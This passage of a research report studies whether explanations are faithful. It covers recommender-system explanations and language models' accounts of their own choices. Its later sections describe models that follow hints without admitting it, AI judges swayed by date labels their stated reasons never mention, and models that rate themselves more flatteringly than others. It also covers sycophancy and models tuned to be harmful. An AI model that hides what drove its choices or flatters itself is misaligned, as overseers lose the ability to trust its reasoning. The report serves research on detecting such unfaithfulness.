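Knowing the teacher's preference is also not enough to predict what the student will learn. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, and found that training tends to raise the student's preferences for similar traits too. The student's preference for a competing trait often rose more than its preference for the teacher's trait.

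This limits explanations that cite the content of training examples. An influence function might correctly identify a list of numbers as a cause of the model's liking for cats, and retraining without such lists might confirm it, but someone reading the list would find nothing about cats. A search for readable features could fail for the same reason, so finding no suspicious content doesn't prove that the data is harmless.

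Another option is to describe what the data does to a model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents SALVE, a method that searches for a written prompt that reflects the hidden trait. SALVE recovered such prompts from the selected preference pairs. The prompt is a readable description of what the pairs teach, but it doesn't show which part of each pair teaches it.

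### One person's ratings and millions of comparisons

"Because you liked X" is easier to establish for a recommender than for an AI model, partly because each rating is a larger share of the evidence. Removing the lowest of four ratings raised the film's average by 0.83. If the film had 1,000 ratings with the same average, removing a rating of 1 would raise that average by only 0.0025.

Suppose a model's output also varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. An effect of 0.83 would be easy to detect. For an effect of 0.0025 to be twice its standard error, researchers would need about 128 training runs with the rating and another 128 without it. They could train a small recommender that many times, but not a large language model.

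Pooled comparisons also repeat each other. If thousands of annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, removing any one vote would barely change the model's preference, even though the votes together produced it. LIBRA had the same problem with the two similar detective novels. PRINCE could solve it for one user by searching through a few dozen actions, but with 15,000 preference pairs, researchers need a way to group the data before they start, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals.

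The recommender tests are also narrower. LIBRA and PRINCE identify which of the user's own actions mattered, while leaving everyone else's in place. In matrix factorization, the vector for *Titanic* comes mostly from other users' ratings, and without them Joe might never have been recommended the film. "Because you liked X" can therefore be true and still omit most of the people whose ratings led to the recommendation.

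A chatbot's user usually supplied none of the comparisons that trained it, so researchers have no equally natural set to remove. They could group the comparisons by annotator, topic or style, but they might get a different answer from each grouping. To test whether a model favours lists because annotators did, researchers would have to decide which comparisons express that preference, remove them all and retrain the model.

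## Recommenders' written explanations checked against the evidence

Researchers can test an explanation like "because you liked *Taken*" by removing *Taken* from the user's history and seeing what changes. Many newer recommenders instead write their own sentence, such as "the rooms are quiet and the staff are friendly", and it is less obvious what to remove to test that. Most of these systems learned to write from customers' reviews.

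### Learning to explain from reviews

Early systems filled in a template with a product feature, and reviews were a good source of these. Zhang and Chen describe a toolkit that extracts triplets of an aspect, an opinion and a sentiment, such as "battery", "long-lasting" and positive for a camera.

From about 2017, researchers trained networks to write explanations in whole sentences. They had no large collection of explanations to train on, so they used millions of reviews, each linked to a user, an item and a rating. Suppose Ana gave a hotel five stars and wrote "Lovely quiet rooms." A typical model receives the vectors for Ana and the hotel and learns to predict both the rating and the words. When the site later recommends another hotel, it shows Ana the review the model predicts she would write, as though that were the reason for the recommendation.

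The predicted rating and the written explanation come from the same vectors, but often nothing forces them to agree. A site could predict two stars for a hotel and write that it is wonderful. Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski (2023), in *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations*, argue that an explanation is useless if it conflicts with the predicted rating, and that the usual measures of text quality don't detect such conflicts.

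Much of what people write in reviews doesn't explain anything either. In *Justifying Recommendations using Distantly-Labeled Reviews and Fine-Grained Aspects*, Ni, Li and McAuley (2019) split reviews into short segments and discarded the least promising, such as those containing "I" or "she". Two annotators judged a sample of the rest and considered only 24.8% good justifications. A segment like "The food portions were huge" is a good justification, whereas other diners learn very little from praise for a special date night.

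Reviews are also written after people choose, so they may not give the reasons for the choice. *REASONER* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who buys an iPhone for its brand but then writes about its high price. The researchers asked roughly 3,000 people to choose tags explaining why they wanted to watch a short video, and afterwards to choose tags for what they were most satisfied with in it. On average, only 36% of the tags a person chose at either point were chosen at both. Carelessness may explain some of the difference, because the researchers removed people only if more than a third of their repeated answers conflicted. Still, what people like about something afterwards seems to be a poor guide to why they chose it.

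Even a perfect record of Ana's reasons wouldn't show why the software recommended a hotel. If it ranks hotels only by other guests' bookings, it has no information about quiet rooms, however often its explanations mention them. Training on reviews therefore encourages explanations that rationalize a recommendation instead of reporting how it was made.

### Three things a sentence can get right

Suppose a travel site ranks hotels for Ana by how often guests with similar bookings chose them and by whether their listings include facilities she has searched for. It puts the Hotel Aurora first, but would have put it third if the listing hadn't included a pool. The pool closed last year. Ana's reviews praise quiet rooms and complain about late-night noise. The Aurora has quiet rooms and a lively rooftop bar.

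| Explanation | True of the hotel | Fits Ana's taste | Helped to put it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has quiet rooms" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It has a lively rooftop bar" | Yes | No | No |
| "It has a pool" | No | Yes | Yes |

The first explanation is probably the most useful to Ana, but it is a rationalization. The site has no data on noise, so it would have ranked the hotel first even if the rooms were noisy. The third faithfully reports the reason for the ranking but repeats a mistake in the listing, and it is the only one that would help an engineer find that mistake.

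Researchers can check whether a written explanation is true of the item, fits the user, or is faithful to the model. Many studies use "faithful" for more than one of these.

### Comparing statements with reviews

*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) tested six systems on Amazon reviews of toys, clothing, beauty products, sports goods and mobile phones. A language model first broke each review into atomic statements, each giving one opinion about one attribute.

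In one example, a customer bought a sweater as a gift for a sister and mentioned having bought from the brand for years. The method extracted three statements: the design is cute, the material feels cheap and the sweater runs true to size. A fixed rule then combined them into a reference explanation, in which the user would appreciate the design, may dislike the material and seems indifferent to the sizing. The method discarded the gift and the customer's history with the brand as irrelevant, though either could be the real reason for the purchase.

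Another language model compared each system's explanation with the reference. Precision is the share of the explanation's statements that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's statements that the explanation covers. The table shows three of the six systems.

| Category | Precision, Att2Seq (2017) | Precision, PETER (2021) | Precision, XRec (2024) | Recall, XRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
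| Toys | 23% | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| Clothing | 27% | 24% | 30% | 28% |
| Beauty | 26% | 23% | 28% | 30% |
| Sports | 26% | 24% | 33% | 20% |
| Mobile phones | 28% | 22% | 32% | 29% |

Precision ranged from 4% to 33%, with XRec scoring highest, for sports. Yet BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 out of 1. Two explanations can share most of their wording but make different claims about the product. For example, "The user would appreciate this product because the material is soft" differs by only one word from a sentence that calls the material thick.

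XRec uses a language model with 7 billion parameters, but it did only slightly better than Att2Seq, a small recurrent network. Making the text agree with the predicted rating didn't help much either. CER, a version of PETER that Raczyński and colleagues designed for that purpose, had about the same precision as PETER.

The ranking of the systems depends on which judge is used. Kabongo and Guigue also used a smaller model trained to detect whether one statement implies or contradicts another. On its measure of precision, which subtracts contradiction from support, XRec came last in all five categories, although the first judge had ranked it highest in four of them. Both judges gave every system low scores, so that finding is more reliable than any comparison between systems.

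Most of the statements could be true even when precision is low. If an explanation mentions that a sweater is warm and the customer didn't write about warmth, the statement counts as unsupported even if the sweater is warm. Another customer's review of the same sweater might also score badly. The benchmark therefore measures a mix of whether statements are true of the item and whether they fit the user. It doesn't test whether they are faithful to the model, because a system could get a perfect score by predicting exactly what the customer would write, whatever its reasons for recommending the sweater.

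### True statements that don't suit the user

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, separate the first two targets. They imagine someone who likes light-hearted, comforting films and gets a recommendation for a prison drama. The film has themes of hope that might appeal to them, but the explanation praises its realistic depiction of suffering. The statement is true, but it gives the user a reason to avoid the film. Wang and Liu call this a preference-inconsistent explanation.

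To measure the problem, they extract the features that an explanation mentions and calculate two error rates. The factual error rate is the share of those features that the item doesn't have. The preference error rate is the share that fail both of these tests:

- The user has written positively about the feature in past reviews.
- The feature's embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.4 with the average embedding of the features the user has praised.

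If an explanation mentions four features, and the item lacks one of them and two fail both tests, its error rates are 25% and 50%. A feature the user has never mentioned can count against an explanation as much as one they hate, so the measure detects a lack of support rather than a contradiction.

Their remedy, PURE, chooses the evidence before writing the explanation. It searches a knowledge graph, a network of facts about items, for paths of up to three links between the recommended item and things the user already likes. It favours paths that match the user's history and avoids very general connections, such as a genre shared by thousands of films. A language model then writes an explanation from a few varied paths. The table compares PURE with G-Refer, which also retrieves evidence from a graph.

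| Dataset | Factual errors, G-Refer | Factual errors, PURE | Preference errors, G-Refer | Preference errors, PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 11.2% | 9.8% | 45.5% | 16.8% |
| Amazon films and TV | 9.5% | 8.2% | 31.5% | 14.5% |
| Yelp | 18.6% | 7.3% | 55.2% | 12.1% |

On books, the two systems were almost equally accurate about the facts, but G-Refer made nearly three times as many preference errors. When Wang and Liu limited PURE to facts directly linked to the item, its factual errors on Yelp fell slightly, to 6.8%, but its preference errors rose to 39.5%, so checking only the facts would have made the limited version look better even though it was worse.

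Some of PURE's advantage may come from how it selects evidence, because it looks for similarity to the user's history, which the measure also rewards. Graduate students read summaries of users' past reviews and compared 450 pairs of explanations from PURE and G-Refer. When they clearly preferred one explanation, the measure matched their preference 92.7% of the time on average, which is somewhat reassuring. But the students weren't the users, so they, like the measure, were judging fit from the users' past reviews.

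Neither error rate measures how faithful an explanation is to the model. Suppose a recommender picked the prison drama because people who watch bleak films rated it highly. The explanation about suffering would be closer to the real cause, and replacing it with one about hope would make it more appealing but less faithful. Wang, Cui and colleagues warn in their survey that personalizing explanations can make them one-sided, because the software learns to mention an item's good points and leave out the bad ones. The user then gets a distorted picture, even if every statement is true.

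### Comparing explanations with people's own reasons

*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) describes RecPIE, a system that writes explanations before it makes a prediction. A language model reads a list of places someone has visited, then writes one reason they might like a new place and one reason they might not. A recommender converts both texts to numbers and uses them, along with the visits, to predict a rating. Reinforcement learning rewards the language model for explanations that make the predictions more accurate. On Google Maps data, RecPIE's prediction error was 3.3% lower than the best alternative's.

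The explanation therefore contributes to the score, unlike one written afterwards. But the recommender may not use the text as a human reader would. For instance, the score might depend on an enthusiastic tone and not on the reason given. Wang, Li and Chen acknowledge that a useful explanation isn't guaranteed to be faithful.

One of their checks uses the REASONER dataset, in which users gave their own reasons for wanting to watch a video. RecPIE's explanations covered about 30% of the aspects in the users' reasons, compared with 28% for PETER, the next best system. This tests how well the explanations fit the user, and people's stated reasons are better evidence of that than reviews are. It can't test faithfulness to a recommender, because Chen and colleagues showed people randomly chosen videos.

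For a second check, Wang, Li and Chen selected by hand four of what they call white-box cases, where the cause of a recommendation is supposed to be known. In one, a person whose last five visits include Joy Sushi and Yugen Ramen gets a recommendation for a Japanese tapas restaurant. An explanation passes if it mentions Joy Sushi or Yugen Ramen. RecPIE and the four systems compared with it passed every time.

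However, the causes in these cases came from common sense, not from inspecting the recommender, which could have relied on the person's visit to In-N-Out Burger. The test is also easy to pass by chance. Two of the five places in each case count as correct, so explanations that named two places at random would pass each case 70% of the time and all four 24% of the time. Wang, Li and Chen describe the check as a basic test of whether explanations pick up obvious preferences, and they rightly group it with their evidence about the user.

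They tested faithfulness to the model separately, with a counterfactual test. They took a place mentioned in the explanation out of the person's history and measured how much the predicted rating changed, then did the same with a place the explanation didn't mention. The table shows the ratio of the two average changes. A ratio of 1 means that the mentioned places mattered no more than the others.

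| System | Effect of mentioned places relative to others |
|---|---|
| RecPIE | 1.71 |
| TallRec | 1.49 |
| ExpCTR | 1.35 |
| LLM2ER-EQR | 1.16 |
| PETER | 1.04 |

RecPIE's explanations contain information about what influenced its predictions, while PETER's contain almost none by this measure. But the places RecPIE left out still had 58% as much effect as those it mentioned. The researchers also kept the explanation unchanged when they removed a place from the history, so the recommender could still read about Joy Sushi after that visit was gone. The ratio therefore doesn't include any influence a visit had through the explanation.

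This test shows only which places mattered, but RecPIE's explanations also attribute tastes to the person. The one for the tapas restaurant cites a taste for authentic flavours and thoughtful presentation. Removing the sushi restaurant can't show whether the recommender used either quality, because that removes everything else about the restaurant too.

### Writing from the features that produced the score

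Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, reject the practice of treating reviews as explanations. They found that on TripAdvisor, PETER produced only about 8 different sentences for every 100 explanations, whereas real reviews contained 98. Sentences that repetitive can't say much about why each guest got a particular hotel. FIRE still uses reviews, but as data for the recommender:

1. A language model extracts users' needs and items' features from past reviews, and software groups similar phrases together.
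2. For each user and item, the software counts how often each group appears and adds up the ratings that accompanied it.
3. A model made of decision trees uses these numbers to predict a positive, neutral or negative rating. SHAP, the method described earlier for finding which words affect a reward model's score, estimates how much each number contributed.
4. A language model receives descriptions of the largest contributors, along with the predicted rating, and writes the explanation.

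The readable features reduced accuracy little, if at all. FIRE predicted ratings at least as well as six other systems on Amazon and Yelp, and almost as well as the best of them on TripAdvisor.

Sani and colleagues compare FIRE with PRAG, which writes explanations from sentences retrieved from other people's reviews. PRAG might mention a leaky shower because a guest complained about one. The researchers describe PRAG as faithful to the data and FIRE as faithful to the model. In this report's terms, PRAG is designed to say true things about the item, and its explanation can be right about the shower even if the shower did not affect the recommendation.

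FIRE's design gives it a better claim to faithfulness than training on reviews does, but the language model used in the last step can undo some of that advantage. SHAP might show that a guest's need for comfort and a hotel's spacious bathrooms both raised the score, but not that the recommender connected them. The language model adds that connection because it is instructed to, sometimes with odd results, such as spacious bathrooms that meet a guest's "connectivity needs".

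The published algorithm also selects features by the size of their contribution, whether they raised or lowered the score. It then passes on their descriptions without indicating which they did. Unless the prompt supplies this some other way, the explanation could present a feature that counted against a hotel as a reason to recommend it.

Sani and colleagues count an explanation as a failure if it mentions only the user's needs and no feature of the item. But such an explanation can arise because the largest contributions all come from the user's side, in which case it may be accurate. For example, Joe's habit of rating films 0.3 stars below average lowers his predicted rating for every film, and an explanation that had to cite something about *Titanic* would hide this.

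The main measure of alignment again compares FIRE's explanations with users' reviews. FIRE identified the need expressed in the review 50% to 57% of the time, depending on the dataset, and the item's feature 24% to 50% of the time. PRAG did worse on most of these comparisons but slightly better on item features on Yelp. These results mostly measure how well the explanations fit the user. Measuring their faithfulness to the model would require a counterfactual test of the features they cite.

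### The same distinction for language models

Explanations of a preference-tuned model's choices have the same three targets: the response, the annotators' preferences, and what caused the model's choice. Suppose a reward model scores one answer about a treaty above another, and an explanation attributes this to the higher-scoring answer's correct date. If the other answer's date is wrong and annotators prefer correct answers, the explanation is true of the response and fits the annotators' preferences. But the reward model may have given the higher score only because that answer had headings.

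A counterfactual test could show whether the date error caused the preference, which looking up the treaty can't do. If correcting the date in the losing answer didn't change that answer's score, but removing the headings from the winning answer lowered its score, the explanation would be right about the date but wrong about the reason for the preference.

Better fact-checking could make such a rationalization harder to spot. A system that retrieves reliable evidence will make fewer false statements, and a false statement is sometimes the only visible sign that an explanation is unreliable. A later section describes how often people miss even those. A language model rewarded for giving true and relevant reasons may learn to find the best available argument for whatever it chose. To test whether it can also report the real reason, researchers need cases where they already know what caused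 the choice.

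## Language models' own accounts compared with known causes

Researchers can check whether a model gives the right reason for a choice when they already know the cause. They introduce a cause themselves, for example by adding a hint to the prompt or training the model to favour certain features, and confirm that it changes the model's choices. They then ask the model for its reasons and compare these with the known cause. Psychologists had already used this design on people.

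### People's accounts of their own choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment from Nisbett and Wilson's classic *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). People compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they instead gave reasons based on differences that did not exist.

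Experiments on "choice blindness" go further by swapping the choice itself. In the original version, participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly switched the photographs and asked participants why they had chosen the face they now saw. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues note in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) that participants pointed out only 13% of the swaps. In most of the other cases, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

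Wu had 50 people label preference pairs. On four occasions, each participant saw the response they had not chosen under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a reply explaining why people associated Venus with Lucifer. When the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, appeared as their choice, they praised it as "specific and accurate". The reasons annotators write for their labels may therefore describe the text on the screen rather than what led to the choice.

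However, Grassi and colleagues found that participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, widened after swaps whether or not the participant said anything. Many of those who said nothing had probably noticed the swap.

After 15 language models had each judged a pair of responses, Wu also falsely told them that they had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some of this apparent self-knowledge came from rereading, because the models could still see their original judgment and reasoning. When the original judgment contained only a label, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly easier to mislead.

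In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), models based their explanations on whatever choice was already in the context. They could repeat the true reason when researchers had put that in the context too. An explanation that fits an earlier choice is therefore weak evidence of what caused that choice.

### Hints in the prompt

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Turpin and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was the first option. Models then tended to choose the first option for the new question too, and their reasoning didn't mention the pattern.

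*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Anthropic, applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked multiple-choice exam questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. They used six kinds of hint:

- the user suggests an answer;
- an earlier reply, written by the researchers but attributed to the model, gives the answer;
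- a black square marks the correct option in ten examples and the hinted option in the real question;
- a tag in the question's metadata lists the answer;
- a piece of grading code accepts only one answer;
- a message says that the model has gained unauthorized access to the system, and gives the answer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with openly available parameters, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, Young searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to three other AI judges.

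| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

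The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. The word search counts any reference to that opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the opinion made a difference. If a model writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then settles on B, the word search counts the reference even though the model presents the answer as its own conclusion.

Acknowledgment also varied between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, according to Claude Sonnet 4. The number of parameters active at a time explained little of this variation.

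Users often see only the final answer, where models mention hints much less often than in their reasoning. A rough word search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, in 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model, models acknowledged it only in their reasoning 55.4% of the time and in neither text 11.8% of the time. Young interprets the gap as suppression. But an answer is usually a summary, and nobody had asked these models what had influenced them, so the omission may reflect what answers normally contain.

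Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the Anthropic test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had stopped relying on such tests because its newer models supposedly no longer followed the hints. Redwood Research found that all of these newer models still followed hints, though they followed wrong ones less often than the older models did. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned them. For most of the newest models, however, researchers can see only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a mention of the hint.

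All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes reach the correct answer on a second try without any hint. When the researchers removed questions where this had happened, the median gap fell to 19 points but remained in every model. The remaining gap may exist because a model can support a correct answer with a sound argument instead of mentioning the hint. If so, an explanation can be correct about the question and still omit what changed the answer.

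The exact percentages are uncertain, though the finding that models often omit an influence is more secure. Redwood Research couldn't reproduce the 39% for DeepSeek-R1 with a recent judge model, which rated the reasoning as far more faithful. An older judge, Claude 3 Opus, gave a figure close to the original from the same transcripts.

### Labels that sway an AI judge

Exam questions have right answers, so they test only indirectly how models explain preferences. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) introduced known causes into preference judgments. Six language models each chose the better of two responses and gave a short reason. The researchers added a false label to each response, for instance dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts.

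Swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first factual answer by 30 percentage points, always in favour of the text with the newer date. For creative writing, the swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. Neither model's reasons ever mentioned the dates. Labels saying that a human, an expert or a language model had written the response also influenced the judges, but at most about 2% of their reasons mentioned the labels.

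Two models did mention the dates of factual answers, Gemma 3 in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%. The swap still moved their choices by 37 and 32 points. On creative texts, their choices shifted almost as much, but they mentioned the dates in only 0% and 5% of their reasons. How often a model mentions an influence is therefore a poor guide to how strong the influence is.

The models were mostly old by 2026, and the request for a short reason left little room to mention secondary influences. Even so, a developer who checked these judges by reading their reasons would have missed most of the bias. The test shows that the stated reasons were incomplete, but it can't show whether the qualities they included, such as clarity or detail, affected the choice. Checking that requires edits to the response like those used to train RewardExplainer.

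### Tendencies learned in training

When a preference was learned in training, the prompt contains no hint for the model to mention. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues studied this case by fine-tuning models on examples of risky choices, without any text describing the choices as risky, and then asking the models about themselves. In an example given in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries answered "Risk-seeking". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), another model, trained on examples of insecure code, could state that the code it wrote was insecure.

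A model's description of its own behaviour can change when the behaviour does. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tuned GPT-4.1 models on data that made them behave harmfully, then on data that reversed this. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first stage than before it or after the second.

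The reports in these experiments were broadly accurate, but that doesn't show how the models produced them. Training a model to take risks may make it more likely to use words about risk, including when it describes itself. A model can also easily get a single word like "risk-seeking" right by chance, so asking it for a set of numbers is a much harder test.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

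Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and each character had a randomly generated weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character's choice was the option with the higher total:

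score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here each w is a weight and each a is an attribute's value on a common scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and Macbeth has these weights:

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Condo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ceiling height | 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Walkable neighbourhood | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Natural light | −30 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Quiet | 50 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
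| **Total score** | | **36** | **29** |

Macbeth takes condo A. This is the same calculation as in matrix factorization, except that every position has a name. A recommender built this way could give Macbeth a true explanation, that it chose condo A mainly for its high ceilings. Can a language model that has learned the same weights also explain its choice accurately?

The experiment had four steps:

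1. Train the model on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The training data show the options and the choice but never the weights.
2. Have the model make 50 new choices for each character, and use logistic regression to estimate the weights it actually uses.
3. In separate conversations, show the model a pair of options and ask how heavily it is weighing each attribute, without asking for a choice. Average its answers over ten such requests.
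4. Compare the reported weights with those estimated from its choices.

Because the weights are random, common sense doesn't help the model guess them. Macbeth, for example, is as likely to prefer a low ceiling as a high one. The model also can't work out the weights by rereading its choices, because no conversation contains both a choice and a report. To check for guessing, Plunkett and colleagues asked the same questions of the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences.

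The researchers then trained the models to report the weights by giving them the correct ones for 50 characters. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two groups and repeated this. Finally, they tested reports about 100 characters who had not appeared in any training. For these characters, the models' choices, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like, depended on what they already associated with the character.

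| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Characters' true weights and those the tuned model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used and the original model's guesses | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and reported, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

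The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. GPT-4o's reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights it used when the correlation is 0.54, and about 55% when it is 0.74. The reports contain information about the model's choices, but any single reported weight could be far off.

The training seems to have taught the models something more general about reporting weights than to stop giving common-sense answers. The weights in their training were random, so the models could have improved just by dropping those answers. But common sense probably did guide the choices involving the new characters, so dropping it should have made the reports about those choices less accurate, and they became more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test other kinds of self-report.

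People can also report, with some accuracy, what drives their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Other people who saw all the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy identified the weights less accurately.

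Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with these results, but the figures aren't equivalent. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights of all their characters. In addition, about half of the people choosing homes in the study by Morris and colleagues relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report.

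The result for people seems to contradict the stockings experiment, but the two studies tested different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues asked about qualities that people normally consider, such as the size of a home. Few people would think of position as a reason to prefer a pair of stockings, and Nisbett and Wilson reported that nearly everyone denied its influence even when asked about it directly. Similarly, language models' reported weights for five named attributes are moderately accurate, but their explanations often leave out a hint or a date. Nobody asked the models about the hint or the date, so a direct question might have drawn a more faithful answer. The denials in the stockings experiment are a reason to doubt this, and none of these experiments asked a model both open-ended and direct questions about the same choices.

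Plunkett's models also differ from ordinary chatbots. They learned from examples of the right choice, not through RLHF or direct preference optimization, and they learned to choose for a named character, such as Macbeth. A chatbot's preference for bullet points applies across thousands of unrelated prompts and has no such name attached to it.

### Repeating the experiment with other models

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) ran the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All learned to choose as the characters would, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report the learned weights accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave reports that were negatively correlated with the weights they used, so believing those reports would have been worse than ignoring them. Atkinson and colleagues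 have no firm explanation for this.

In a tuned version of the largest model, accurate reporting came long after accurate choosing:

| Training steps | True weights and weights used | Weights used and weights reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model improved only a little at choosing between these points, but its reports went from nearly useless to fairly accurate. With Gemma 4, strong reporting again appeared only in the larger of two models, and only under some training settings. In that model, it developed only along with accurate choosing.

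Atkinson and colleagues also looked inside the models to see whether the reports came from the same source as the choices. They compared 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the small correction added by training contributed to a model's choices and to its reports. The two patterns of contributions were more alike in the models that reported accurately (average similarity 0.34) than in the others (0.08).

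They then tested this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the other task's behaviour returned. The models that reported accurately needed an eighth to a twelfth as many parts to recover the same amount. This suggests that the learned preferences produce both the models' choices and their reports, as a faithful self-report requires.

The method can't certify an individual model, because the similarity scores of the two groups overlap. A model that reports accurately but has a low score might base its choices and its reports on separate things it learned. Within a single model, similarity only weakly predicted which characters' weights the model reported well (a correlation of 0.20). The preferences were also unusually simple, with five weights combined by addition.

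### Inside information or a good guess

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain what philosophers call privileged access. A person can tell they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to rely on outward signs. If a language model has similar access, its reports about itself should contain information that an outsider can't get from its behaviour.

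The usual test is to train one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same records. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. Both models are small, and Atkinson and colleagues found accurate self-reports only in much larger models, so this result may not apply to larger ones.

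In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied 12 systems, including large models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. For example, they recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, for each school or university subject. They then checked how well different sources predicted which situations would produce more of the behaviour.

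| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
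| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's account of itself was no better than its account of AI in general. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Models predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from a generic agent.

This is consistent with the findings of Plunkett and colleagues. Their random weights were specific to the tuned model, so a theory of how AI systems usually behave couldn't have produced accurate reports. Blandfort and Pawar studied behaviour that models have after ordinary training, and much of it is common to many models. A chatbot that reports a preference for headings and lists may likewise be right because the report matches how chatbots usually behave. Asking it about chatbots in general, and asking other chatbots about themselves, would show whether its answer contains anything specific to it.

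Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states as such, not merely respond to them, in addition to having privileged access. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge. While learning to choose for Macbeth, the model may have stored something like "Macbeth wants high ceilings", and may later recall it without monitoring any decision.

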